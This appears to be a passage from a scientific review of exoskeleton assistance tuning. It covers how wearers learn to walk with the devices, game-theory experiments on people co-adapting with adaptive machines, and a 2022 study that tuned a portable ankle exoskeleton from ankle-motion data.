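Poggensee and Collins think these people learned a defensive way of walking. The search began each day with the peak at 45% of the stride, far earlier than the 54% where the successful searches ended, and had only four generations to find something better. The settings it tried also varied more, with a summed variance of 93, compared with 71 over the first two days and 33 over the last two in the continued optimization group. Someone who may get an unhelpful push at any moment has good reason to walk in a way that copes with any push, even if it takes little advantage of a good one.

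The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the group had both more variation and worse assistance. Separating the two effects would take a group that practised with many different control laws that were all good. Nobody also tested the groups on a completely new control law, where the defensive gait might have done well. Research on other skills suggests that varied practice helps people transfer what they have learned.

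Wide variation early and narrow variation later worked best. An optimizer produces this schedule as a by-product if it converges, but not if it keeps restarting.

### Less power from the motor, less effort from the user

As people improved with the generic curve, the exoskeleton delivered less mechanical power to them. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by the speed at which the joint turns, and the torque curve was fixed, so the drop had to come from how people moved their ankles. Poggensee and Collins expected that users had relaxed their calf muscles and so pointed the foot down less at the end of the step, but they did not analyse muscle activity in that paper. Power took about 175 minutes to level off, longer than metabolic cost did.

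Motor power was an unreliable measure of how much the device helped its users. Many engineers had assumed that a device helps by putting as much power as possible into the leg, and the comparison of control laws partly supports them. In trained users, the tuned curves delivered about twice as much power as the generic curve (0.23 versus 0.11 watts per kilogram), but saved only about 27% more energy (1.21 versus 0.95 watts per kilogram). Over time, power fell while the saving grew. An engineer who judged progress by motor power would have concluded that the users were getting worse at using the device.

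In a follow-up, *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, Poggensee and Collins (2024) found that assistance reduced calf muscle activity, but strong assistance increased muscle activity at joints without a motor. They recommend studying this effect over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries. The finding matters here because peak torque was still rising in the 2021 study. An optimizer that measures only whole-body energy will accept extra work at the hip or knee as long as the calf saves more.

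### Do users look for the cheapest way to walk?

The training study showed that people got better but did not test what they were getting better at. Researchers in Max Donelan's laboratory at Simon Fraser University gathered evidence on that question by using exoskeletons to make walking harder in a carefully chosen way.

People normally choose the step frequency that uses the least energy. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) changed which frequency that was by using exoskeletons to resist the motion of the knees. On one day, the resistance rose with step frequency, so slower steps took less energy than before relative to faster ones. On another day, it fell with step frequency, which favored faster steps. If people search for the lowest energy use, they should step more slowly on the one day and faster on the other.

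For the first 12 minutes after the resistance came on, the participants kept their old step frequency, although a small change would have made walking easier. The experimenters then had them spend 15 minutes trying high and low step frequencies, partly on their own and partly in time with a metronome. When they could choose again, they moved straight away towards the frequency that now took the least energy. They ended up stepping 5.7% slower when fast steps took more energy and 6.9% faster when slow steps did. These changes saved about 8% and 4% of the energy they would have used at their old step frequency.

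Selinger and colleagues also tested whether people were just avoiding resistance. They used the metronome to hold people at a step frequency with less resistance than the new energy minimum, then turned it off. Within seconds, people returned to the minimum despite the higher resistance there. Breathing and blood chemistry change too slowly to guide such a quick return, so the walkers had probably learned to predict which step frequency would use the least energy. This is good evidence that users often pursue the same objective as an optimizer that minimizes metabolic energy use, at least for step frequency on a level treadmill.

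### Getting the search started

The 12 minutes without any change suggest that users may not adapt to a device by themselves. On a treadmill, step frequency varies by only 1 or 2% from step to step, which is perhaps too little to reveal that a better gait exists. Walking varies more outdoors, so Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, had ten people walk around a running track and over hilly, winding paths in the same kind of knee exoskeleton, with the electronics in a backpack.

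Over 20 minutes and two kilometres, step frequency varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill. People took an average of 451 steps within 2% of the gait that required the least energy and would have saved them 8%. They still did not adapt, and their average step frequency was 121.7 steps a minute at the start and 121.9 at the end.

Exposure to a better gait was evidently not enough. Wong and colleagues suspect that people had trouble working out which of many changes made a step easier, a problem machine learning researchers call credit assignment. An easier step outdoors may have been slower, wider or lower than the one before, or it may have been downhill. On a level treadmill with a metronome, step frequency is almost the only thing that changes, so its effect on effort is much easier to detect. The hills may also have made the task harder because the best step frequency in this exoskeleton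 could differ between a climb and a descent. Twenty minutes is also short, since people who needed two hours on a treadmill might need days outdoors.

Learning several things at once is hard, even in the laboratory. In *Mechanisms of energy optimization in human walking* (Abram, 2021), a treadmill changed its slope according to how people stepped, so that wider, slower steps took the least energy. People had learned to adjust their step width in an earlier experiment where that was all they had to learn, but when they had to learn both, they adjusted only their step frequency. If exoskeleton users are limited in the same way, adding more parameters to a control law could create ways to save energy that users never learn.

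These results also suggest why the continued optimization group may have learned faster than the static group. An optimizer that tries new settings disturbs the user's habits, much as the metronome did. But the static group also learned, with no outside disturbance beyond the device itself, so further disturbance seems to speed up learning without being essential. Individuals also differ, and in an earlier treadmill experiment with the knee exoskeleton, 6 of 36 people began adapting before anyone guided them.

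### Learning without noticing

That figure comes from McAllister, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Energy optimization during walking involves implicit processing*, who asked whether people have to pay attention to find the gait that uses less energy. They repeated the knee exoskeleton experiment while participants listened to a stream of tones and pressed a button to show whether each tone was higher or lower than the last. If finding the best step frequency takes conscious effort, this distraction should make it harder.

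Eleven people took part. Three began adapting before the metronome guided them, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis, as they had done with such early adapters in the earlier experiment. The remaining eight lowered their step frequency by 3.8%, close to the 4.0% drop among 14 undistracted people in the earlier experiment. Performance on the tones did not clearly worsen.

Afterwards, participants described in writing what they had done, and raters scored the answers for awareness from 0 to 6. When asked whether they had changed how they walked, the distracted people averaged 0.1 and the undistracted people 2.9, but the undistracted people adapted no better.

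The groups were too small to rule out a partial effect. McAllister and colleagues calculated that they would have seen a match this close less than once in 500 times if the distraction had blocked adaptation completely, but about once in 12 times if it had halved it. Conscious strategy may therefore contribute to adaptation, but it clearly isn't necessary, and a designer can't rely on asking users whether they have finished adapting.

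### From general to specific variation

If the nervous system has to find out which changes save energy, a beginner should vary many aspects of walking and an expert should vary fewer. In *General variability leads to specific adaptation toward energy optimal policies*, Abram, Poggensee and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in ten people from the training study, the five in the continued optimization group and the five in the static group. They measured step frequency, the ankle's range of motion, and the activity of two calf muscles. To separate quick variation from slow learning, they counted only changes within about 30 steps.

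The figures come from the version of the paper in Abram's thesis. On the first day, generic assistance raised the variability of all four measures above their unassisted levels, by 56% for step frequency, 21% and 46% for the two muscles, and 279% for ankle motion. By the last day, variability had fallen 18 to 39% from its first-day level and was back to normal for step frequency and one of the muscles. The average values of some measures had also changed, and these changes were associated with lower energy use. Measures that adapted quickly also lost their extra variability quickly.

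Abram and colleagues interpret this as a search that starts broad and then narrows to what still needs improving. The data fit that account, but some of the variation may not have been exploration. A motor that pulls on the ankle will make it move less regularly whether or not the person is trying anything out. After six days, ankle motion was still more than twice as variable as normal. A correlation between changes in gait and energy savings also can't prove that the early variation caused the learning.

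Attempts to speed up learning by adding variation have had mixed results. In a Queen's University thesis, *The Effects of Gait Variability and Encouraged Exploration on Adaptation*, people in ankle exoskeletons were verbally prompted to try different ways of walking. The exoskeletons reduced their energy use by 11.5%, but the exploration had no effect on how well they adapted. In *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation*, Wang, Avraham and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for the automatic correction of movement errors, which is a different kind of learning from the search for lower energy use. Variation probably helps when it shows people a clearly better option and little else changes at the same time, as with the metronome, but telling someone to walk differently meets neither condition.

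Another recent paper, *Real-Time Estimation of User Adaptation During Hip Exosuit-Assisted Walking*, describes a model that uses motion sensors on the body to estimate how far a person has adapted. The data came from a small group of young men who walked with one fixed control law on six consecutive days, so the model is only a proof of concept. A reliable version would let an optimizer discount measurements from a user's first hours, or wait to raise the torque until the person was ready.

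Learning also distorts what people report about a device. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization on the perception*, a pilot study of a rigid exoskeleton that guided people's legs, participants found the last trial more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait pattern it used. They did not rate the personalized pattern higher than the standard one. If an experimenter always tested a personalized setting last, the effect of practice would look like a benefit of personalization.

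### After the device comes off

Hours of practice with an exoskeleton could also change how people walk without it. Poggensee and Collins did not measure these after-effects, because they were studying assistance during use rather than rehabilitation, which aims for benefits that last after the device comes off.

The knee experiments had different results in the first few minutes after the resistance was switched off. In the experiment by Selinger and colleagues, people kept their new step frequency for minutes, although the old one again took the least energy. In the experiment by McAllister and colleagues, people were back within about 1% of their original step frequency in the three minutes after the switch-off, and most of the return took less than half a minute. Practice before the experiment may explain the difference. McAllister's participants had first walked at a range of step frequencies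 without resistance, so they may have recognized that condition when it returned.

The best evidence on changes over days is a side result in Abram's thesis. The ten people from the training study also walked in normal shoes on every day of the experiment. Their step frequency fell by 0.8% between the first day and the last, and the activity of the two calf muscles fell by 2.7% and 4.0%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The range of ankle motion in the unpowered exoskeleton grew by 5.6%, which was barely significant.

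About nine hours of walking, most of it with assistance, did not obviously change how these people walked without it. But the shoe trials were mixed in random order with the other tests, with five-minute breaks between them, so a short-lived after-effect could have faded before anyone measured it. Muscle activity during easy walking is also a poor test of strength, since a muscle can weaken a good deal before a slow walk becomes difficult. To detect harm from relying on the device, researchers would have to measure strength and unassisted walking before training, right after the device comes off, and weeks later, then compare the results with those of people who had walked just as far without assistance.

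## When person and machine pursue different goals: game experiments

In most walking experiments so far, the optimizer and the user had nearly the same goal, lower energy use. But their goals rarely match exactly. A walker may accept extra effort to protect a sore knee, and an engineer may program the device to save its battery. The user and the device then have different objectives, and how well each objective is met depends on what both of them do.

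Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. It treats each decision-maker as a player with a quantity to minimize. A machine counts as a player if its algorithm adjusts its behaviour to lower some quantity, and its "goal" is just that quantity.

Two players who each do their best can still reach an outcome that suits neither, because each controls only part of it. This isn't a problem if both are minimizing the same function and it is shaped like a single bowl, since the only point where neither can improve alone is the bottom. If they are minimizing different functions, where they settle depends on who responds to whom.

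### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. Players tend to reach one when each treats the other's action as fixed.

A Stackelberg equilibrium has a leader and a follower. The follower responds as well as it can to whatever the leader does, and the leader chooses an action with that response in mind. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule instead of a single action. For example, an employer might commit to paying a salesperson a bonus for each sale. A well-chosen bonus makes the employer's preferred number of sales the salesperson's best choice too.

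Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people playing against a machine really end up at these points. (*Scientific Reports* published the work in 2025.) They ran three online experiments and report 20 people in each, all paid two dollars for 10 to 14 minutes. A participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number $h$ between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The machine set a second number, $m$, which the participant couldn't see. The bar grew with the person's cost:

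$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

The machine had a different cost:

$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$$

The person's cost is zero at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine's is zero at $h = 0$, $m = 0$, so they can't both get their preferred outcome.

We can find the Nash equilibrium by holding one number fixed at a time. For a given $h$, the slope of the machine's cost as $m$ changes is $m - h$, which is zero when $m = h$, so the machine's best response is to copy the person. For a given $m$, the slope of the person's cost as $h$ changes is $h - m/3 + 2/15$, so the person's best response is $h = m/3 - 2/15$. Both conditions hold only at $h = m = -0.2$.

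If the person leads, the copying becomes part of the person's problem. Substituting $m = h$ into the person's cost gives:

$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

The slope is $\tfrac{4}{5}h - \tfrac{4}{25}$, which is zero at $h = 0.2$. The machine copies $h$, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is $h = m = 0.2$. The person's cost is 0.080 there and 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both.

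At $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, the person's cost would be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010, both lower than at either equilibrium. But the pair wouldn't stay there, because the machine's algorithm could lower its own cost further by moving $m$ down to 0.1.

### How the machine's speed changes the outcome

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent. Sixty times a second, it closed a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its own number and the person's. Each participant played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of $\alpha$. At the lowest value, zero, the machine stayed at −0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.003, it took about four seconds to close half the gap, and with $\alpha$ at 1, it copied the person's number immediately.

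People settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine's action was fixed, and closer to the Stackelberg equilibrium the faster the machine adapted. At the fastest rate, their average position was statistically indistinguishable from the Stackelberg value of 0.2. The fixed-machine result is limited evidence about co-adaptation, because the experimenters had set the machine to its Nash action and the person only had to find the best response to it.

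The machine's speed matters because people learn from how the bar changes when they move. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the person nudges the cursor to the right. If the machine hasn't reacted yet, the bar barely changes, because the slope of the person's cost is zero there. If the machine copies the move immediately, both numbers change and the cost falls with a slope of −0.32, which gives the person a reason to keep going. Chasnov and colleagues point out that changing the machine's speed would not have moved the equilibrium if each player had followed only the slope of their own cost with the other's number held fixed. People must have been taking the machine's reaction into account, knowingly or not.

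Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift in larger games, where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. Thirty people played each version. In one version, the researchers also tested a different display, a small map of shaded dots showing the cost of nearby cursor positions. People who saw the map moved back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The map probably misled them because it showed costs only for the machine's current action, so a player who trusted it would ignore how the machine would respond to a move.

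### A machine that models the person

In the second experiment, the machine set its number by a rule, $m = Lh$, and learned the slope $L$. Trials came in pairs, with a small constant added to the rule in the second trial of each pair. The machine measured how far the constant shifted the person's choice, used this as a model of the person, and chose the best slope given the model.

At the start, $L$ is 1 and the machine copies the person. The theory predicts that a person facing this rule will move 0.2 to the left for every 1 the machine's number rises. Given that model, the machine's best slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. But the person responds differently to the new slope, so the machine must re-estimate, and after repeated updates the slope settles at about 1.35. Game theorists call this end point a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player has a correct model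 of the other and does its best given that model.

After ten rounds, the slopes were close to the predicted values. The actions had clearly left the Stackelberg equilibrium but stopped slightly short of the predicted point. Learning about its opponent left the machine worse off. In theory, its cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each new slope would have been the machine's best choice if the person had kept responding in the same way, but the person's responses changed.

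### Steering the person to the machine's optimum

The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person. It tried two slightly different slopes in a pair of 20-second trials, compared its costs, and changed the slope in the direction that lowered its cost. Machine learning researchers call this a policy gradient method. Over ten rounds, play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the machine's optimum at $h = m = 0$.

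The machine could do this without controlling the cursor because its rule keeps the pair on a straight line through the machine's optimum, and tilting the line changes where along it the bar is smallest. Near that optimum, moving $h$ to the right raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, and raising $m$ lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If $m$ rises by 5/11 for every 1 that $h$ rises, the two effects cancel, and any move along the line makes the bar taller. The person stops there, having found the smallest bar available on the line. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium with the machine as leader.

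The table gives the outcomes that the theory predicts, with costs calculated from the two formulas, and the person's own optimum for comparison.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each models the other correctly | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
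| Machine's optimum (reverse Stackelberg) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Chasnov and colleagues describe the third result as a gain for the machine at the human's expense. That is true compared with the copying machine, since the person's cost is a fifth higher. But that cost is a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, so the person is better off being steered than playing against a machine that stays at −0.2. Different cost functions could make the harm much larger or remove it.

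The statistics for this experiment are less clear-cut than those for the first two. The final actions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, and the slope had not quite reached 5/11. The ratio of the preprint's test statistics to its effect sizes should also be close to the square root of the sample size. It is about 3, which fits a sample of about ten people better than the stated 20. Repeats with a different starting slope, other machine optima and other kinds of cost function gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one sample.

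A person could in principle resist by working out what the machine was doing and refusing to reward the slopes that hurt them. The machine could then take that resistance into account, and so on. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this, but participants had little chance to resist because they couldn't see the machine's number and had no reason to suspect that their good play was teaching the machine how to steer them. The same worry applies to AI assistants that learn which replies change what users do.

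### A machine that finds the person's optimum

A closely related method can work in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), Isa, Ratliff and Burden gave both players the same cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, but displayed it only to the person, as the radius of a circle. The machine received only the two players' actions. It kept an estimate of the best pair of actions, $(\hat h, \hat m)$, and set its own action by the rule $m = L(h - \hat h) + \hat m$, first with one slope $L$ and then with another.

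One round of the one-dimensional game shows how this works. Suppose the machine's estimates are $\hat h = 0.5$ and $\hat m = 0.4$, although the true best point is zero for both. In the first trial, the slope is 0, so the machine stays at 0.4. The person can only change $h$ and moves it to 0, which becomes the new $\hat h$. In the second trial, the slope is 1, and the rule becomes $m = h - 0.1$. The person now faces this cost:

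$$\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - 0.1)^2$$

The cost is lowest at $h = 0.05$, which puts $m$ at −0.05. With a step size of 1, the machine sets $\hat m$ to that value. One round therefore moves the estimate from (0.5, 0.4) to (0, −0.05), and each further round halves the remaining error in $\hat m$.

Eighty people played this version for ten rounds. The machine's estimates quickly converged on the true optimum from eight different wrong starting points. Sixty more people played three larger versions with similar results. When people had to move the cursor in two dimensions, the researchers lengthened the trials from 10 to 25 seconds because the task was harder.

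The result depends on two conditions that an exoskeleton designer can't assume. The machine had no goal apart from the person's, and the experimenters had told people exactly what to minimize. Isa and colleagues name the second condition as the key limitation. With a real wearer, the same procedure would move towards whatever the wearer was minimizing, which might be discomfort over the next minute instead of effort over the next hour. If it worked, it would still be useful because it would need no breathing mask.

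A later poster by the first author, Isa, in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, sets out when a helper of this kind is sure to make progress. If $f$ is the hidden cost, $f^*$ its lowest value and $z_k$ the pair's position after $k$ rounds, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z_k)] - f^* \le \rho^k\,\bigl(f(z_0) - f^*\bigr) + \varepsilon_\infty$$

Since $\rho$ is less than 1, the first term shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. The second term is a noise floor that remains if the person's choices are erratic and rises if the helper reacts more strongly. The guarantee requires a smooth cost with no false minima, and rules that open up useful directions for the person to move in. The poster gives an exoskeleton as an example, but two of the 2017 searches apparently got stuck in local minima, so walking may not meet the condition about false minima.

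### When a fast machine makes things worse

A faster machine helped people in the cursor games, but speed can also hinder them. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) describes interfaces that translate body movements into commands, and users struggled when these adapted rapidly. The difference probably comes from what the user has to learn. A machine that copies the cursor is fast but perfectly predictable. If an interface keeps changing what a movement does, a fast update can invalidate what the user has just learned.

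The same laboratories then tested this with muscle signals. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people follow a moving target with a cursor controlled by their forearm muscles. A strip of electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor velocity. The decoder kept adapting while each person learned to use it.

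The researchers varied the decoder's starting settings, its learning rate, and a penalty on its "effort", which discourages large settings. They modelled the user and decoder as players in a game to predict where the pair would settle. Madduri (2024) reports in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, that only the learning rate affected how well people tracked the target, and that a badly chosen rate could disrupt co-adaptation. The penalty changed how much effort users made but not how well they performed. Presumably a decoder with smaller settings moves the cursor less for the same muscle activity, so the user has to make up the difference. A designer who looked only at tracking scores would have missed this difference in effort.

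Samuel Burden, one of the senior researchers, sees a use for this in rehabilitation, where an interface could elicit muscle activity that people find hard to produce when asked. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that Burden and his colleagues are also planning work on exoskeletons. Meta's research division helped fund the muscle study.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, praises the experiment but disputes part of its interpretation. He argues that the estimates describe how user and decoder behave together and in general don't uniquely determine how the user adapts. The cursor game gives a simple example. When the machine holds its number fixed, a person's best response moves by 1/3 for each change of 1 in that number. When the machine copies the cursor, the same person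 with the same cost should respond to a shift in the machine's rule by moving 1/5 in the opposite direction for each change of 1 in the machine's number. A researcher who measured only one of these responses and called it the person's strategy would make wrong predictions for the other machine. The objection doesn't change the measured effects of the learning rate and the penalty, but it weakens any claim that the model could predict how these users would adapt to a very different decoder.

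### How well cursor games stand in for walking

A treadmill whose speed depends on the walker's step frequency physically implements the machine's rule from the cursor games. Such treadmills produced the strange gaits that Slade and colleagues mention in their review.

The likely cause is that walkers rely heavily on prediction. In 2011, Snaterse and colleagues suddenly changed the speed of an ordinary treadmill and measured how people's step frequency responded. *Fast and slow processes underlie the selection of both step frequency and walking speed* (Pagliara, Snaterse and Donelan, 2014) describes two stages of adjustment. Within the first few steps, people moved towards the frequency that normally suits the new speed, and they then took more than a minute to fine-tune it. If a treadmill instead speeds up whenever steps quicken, the fast adjustment changes the speed, and the new speed triggers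 another adjustment. Walker and treadmill can settle at a speed and step frequency that fit both the walker's habit and the treadmill's rule, even if another gait on the same treadmill would take less energy. A fast machine would then lead to something like a Nash equilibrium, the opposite of what happened with the cursor.

The knee exoskeletons in the experiment by Selinger and colleagues also followed a rule, and people responded as the cursor game results would predict. Once they had explored, they settled near the lowest energy use that the rule allowed. By choosing the rule, the experimenters had also chosen whether people ended up taking slower or faster steps. This kind of steering therefore works in walking too, though here a person designed the rule instead of an algorithm learning it.

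But most of those walkers did not adapt until the experimenters made them explore. A cursor player can sweep across the whole screen in a second and watch the bar respond, with no risk of falling and nothing else to control. A walker has to sense effort through the body while adjusting many things at once. Cursor games are therefore a good test of what people do once they can tell which actions are better, but they are a poor guide to how long people take to find out. The games also can't show user drift, because the experimenters flipped left and right at random between trials to keep people from memorizing the best position.

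Other experiments have produced similar equilibria when people use force instead of watching a bar. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) used a movement version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Pairs of people mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, that person made the cooperative movements. Since people were physically able to make these movements, pairs evidently failed to cooperate because each person controlled only one role. An exoskeleton and a leg are also controlled separately, even though they move the same joint.

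*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports faster settling. Ten people tracked a target with a device that continually estimated how much they cared about accuracy and adjusted its help. The estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds of a person becoming active in the task. The researchers call the results "apparent Nash equilibria" because they are equilibria only under a model of the person that could be wrong.

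The exoskeleton optimizers in the earlier sections are slow by these standards. In the 2017 study, each control law stayed fixed for two minutes, so the walker could not lead by provoking a reaction. The optimizer was the leader because it moved first and the walker responded. If walkers had fully adapted to each control law, the optimizer would have been searching for the lowest energy use given their best response, but it measured them while they were still learning.

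An optimizer in this position is fairly safe for the user as long as it minimizes the user's energy use. But an engineer could have it maximize battery life instead, without changing the search procedure. The user would still adapt as well as possible to each setting, and might never notice the settings drifting towards someone else's goal.

Isa and colleagues plan to try their algorithm in assisted walking and suggest comparing it with optimizers that measure breath. The test would be demanding because the algorithm relies on people having found their best response by the end of each trial. In the cursor game, ten rounds of two trials took a little over three minutes. The average novice in the 2021 study needed 109 minutes to master one control law. If each trial lasted that long, the same search would take about 36 hours of walking, though experienced users would presumably adapt to each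 new control law much faster.

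## Estimating hidden effort outdoors: the 2022 portable exoskeleton

Breath measurements are too slow for tuning an exoskeleton during ordinary walking. Zhang and colleagues collected two minutes of breath data for each control law, which takes more than 200 steps, but about 90% of everyday walks are shorter than 100 steps. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues used ankle movement instead.

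### Comparing instead of measuring

The training data came from ten people in the 2021 training study. They had walked with about 3,600 control laws while the laboratory recorded both their breath and the movement of the exoskeleton's ankle joint. The Stanford researchers summarized each control law in 64 numbers: the average ankle angle in 30 slices of the stride, the average turning speed of the ankle in the same slices, and the four settings of the torque curve. They then took pairs of control laws, subtracted one list of numbers from the other, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability. It predicts which of the two control laws cost less energy according to the breath readings:

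$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot(x_i - x_j)}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two lists, $w$ is a list of 64 weights, and $p_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that the walker uses less energy under control law $i$ than under control law $j$.

Comparing the energy use of two control laws is easier than measuring it for either one, because much of what makes energy use hard to estimate is the same for both. Suppose a person's metabolic cost is $b + v\cdot x$, where $b$ depends on the person's build, fitness and habits, and only $v\cdot x$ depends on how they walk with the device. Estimating the absolute cost requires $b$, which an ankle sensor can't measure. But $b$ cancels out in the difference between the two costs, as does any constant error, such as that from a sensor mounted a few degrees off.

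Monteiro, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance*, estimated energy use every ten seconds from motion sensors on the chest, wrist, waist and ankle. In five people, the average error was 26%. They then used these estimates in a 20-minute search on one person's knee exoskeleton, which reduced energy use by 7.3% compared with zero torque and 5.9% compared with no device. A search can still find a 7% saving despite a 26% error, because an estimate that is always 26% too high still ranks the control laws correctly. But if the error varies from one control law to another, the search may pick the one whose energy use is most underestimated.

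CMA-ES needs only a ranking, so pairwise comparisons suit it well. The computer scores each control law by adding up its probabilities of beating the others. Suppose A has a 73% chance of beating B and an 88% chance of beating C, and B has a 73% chance of beating C. Then A scores 0.73 + 0.88 = 1.61, B scores 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.00, and C scores 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39.

The researchers also calculated how much each input contributed to the model's comparisons over the training data. Peak time contributed about 60%, ankle movement about a third, and peak torque only 4%. Later peaks scored better, as did steps in which the foot pointed further down as the toe left the ground and got there without an early or abrupt push.

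Ankle movement matters more than its share suggests, because all of the personalization in this method comes through the ankle sensor. The model is a weighted sum, so if the ankle always moved the same way, raising a torque setting would either always improve the score or always worsen it. The optimizer would then push every setting to one end of its range and give everyone the same control law. Something similar happened with peak time, which stayed near the latest value allowed, 55% of the stride. Peak torque usually stayed below its limit, so differences in how people's ankles responded must have kept it there.

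### Tuning with both measures

In their 2024 review, Slade and colleagues advise designers to optimize the outcome they care about, measured as directly as possible. If that is impractical, designers should record a surrogate measure and the true outcome together in the laboratory and fit a model to the data. Before relying on the model, they should run the optimization with each measure and compare the two results on the true outcome. A good fit to the training data isn't enough, because optimization pushes the surrogate toward extreme values, where the data may be sparse.

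The 2022 study compared the breath-based and ankle-based searches on a treadmill. Nine healthy young adults, all with at least eight hours of exoskeleton experience, did both in random order. Each search tried 64 control laws. The breath-based search took two minutes per control law, or 128 minutes of walking, and the ankle-based search took 30 seconds per control law, or 32 minutes. On another day, the researchers measured the participants' breath in six-minute trials with each of the two tuned control laws, generic assistance, zero torque and normal shoes.

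The two tuned control laws led to similar metabolic costs, and both did better than the other three conditions. This is the most important result, though with nine people the study could have missed a small disadvantage for the ankle-based search. The settings also agreed to within 5%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both searches started from the same generic settings and the tuned settings stayed centred around them. People who got a high peak torque from one search also tended to get a high one from the other ($R^2 = 0.76$), which is stronger evidence.

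Three of the nine participants, all men, repeated the comparison at a slower speed, at a faster speed and on a 10° slope. The two searches again gave similar results, although the training data came from level walking at a single speed.

A beginner or someone recovering from a stroke may move differently, so designers would have to repeat the test for those groups. An ankle sensor also can't detect when a wearer starts working harder at the hip without moving the ankle differently. Breath readings will eventually rise, but the model's comparisons won't change.

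### An hour on the sidewalk

For the outdoor experiment, the researchers built a battery-powered exoskeleton that weighed 1.2 kilograms per ankle, with a 0.3-kilogram battery at the waist. It could apply up to 54 newton metres of torque. A small computer on the device ran the comparisons and the search. Ten healthy young adults, again experienced users, walked on public sidewalks for about an hour, stopping and starting as in daily life. Spoken prompts such as "Walk as if you were walking to catch a bus" produced a natural range of speeds.

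Testing each control law took 44 steps in a row, few enough that the device could use about 77% of the steps people take in a typical day. If the person stopped too soon, the computer discarded the data and tested the same control law again on the next walk. It also excluded the first six strides with each control law, because people's ankle movements were still changing during those strides in pilot tests.

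Walking speed changes ankle movement too, so the computer compared only control laws from similar speeds. It ran separate searches for slow, medium and fast walking. When it updated the best guess in one search, it also shifted the other two guesses in the same direction by a smaller amount, which helped all three improve quickly at the start.

The outdoor search tuned only peak torque and rise time. The researchers fixed peak time at 54.6% of the stride because the best value had varied little between people or speeds. Since every control law had the same peak time, the model's most influential term no longer affected the comparisons, and the rankings depended mainly on ankle movement.

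On a second day, the researchers tested the tuned settings with a portable breath analyser on a 566-metre outdoor course and then on a treadmill. The table gives the average changes compared with normal shoes:

| Test | Tuned assistance | Generic assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per metre, outdoors | −17% | −9% |
| Chosen walking speed, outdoors | +9% | +5% |
| Metabolic cost, treadmill at 1.25 m/s | −16% | not tested |
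| Metabolic cost, treadmill at 1.5 m/s | −23% | not tested |
| Metabolic cost, 10° slope at 1.25 m/s | −18% | not tested |

These are net benefits, and the treadmill savings were about twice those of the best earlier portable devices. Outdoors, people used part of the benefit to walk 9% faster, so although they used 17% less energy per metre, they used only about 10% less per minute.

Generic assistance provided about half of the outdoor benefit, but personal tuning may not account for all of the other half. The generic settings came from treadmill searches, and the outdoor searches led to higher torques, perhaps because people felt steadier outside. The researchers acknowledge that generic settings averaged from outdoor walking might have done better. The study may also underestimate the benefit of tuned assistance, because several people reached the motor's maximum torque and the search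 was still improving its estimates after an hour.

The outdoor test confirms that the tuned settings saved energy. But nobody ran a breath-based search outdoors for comparison, so we don't know how close those settings came to the best available.

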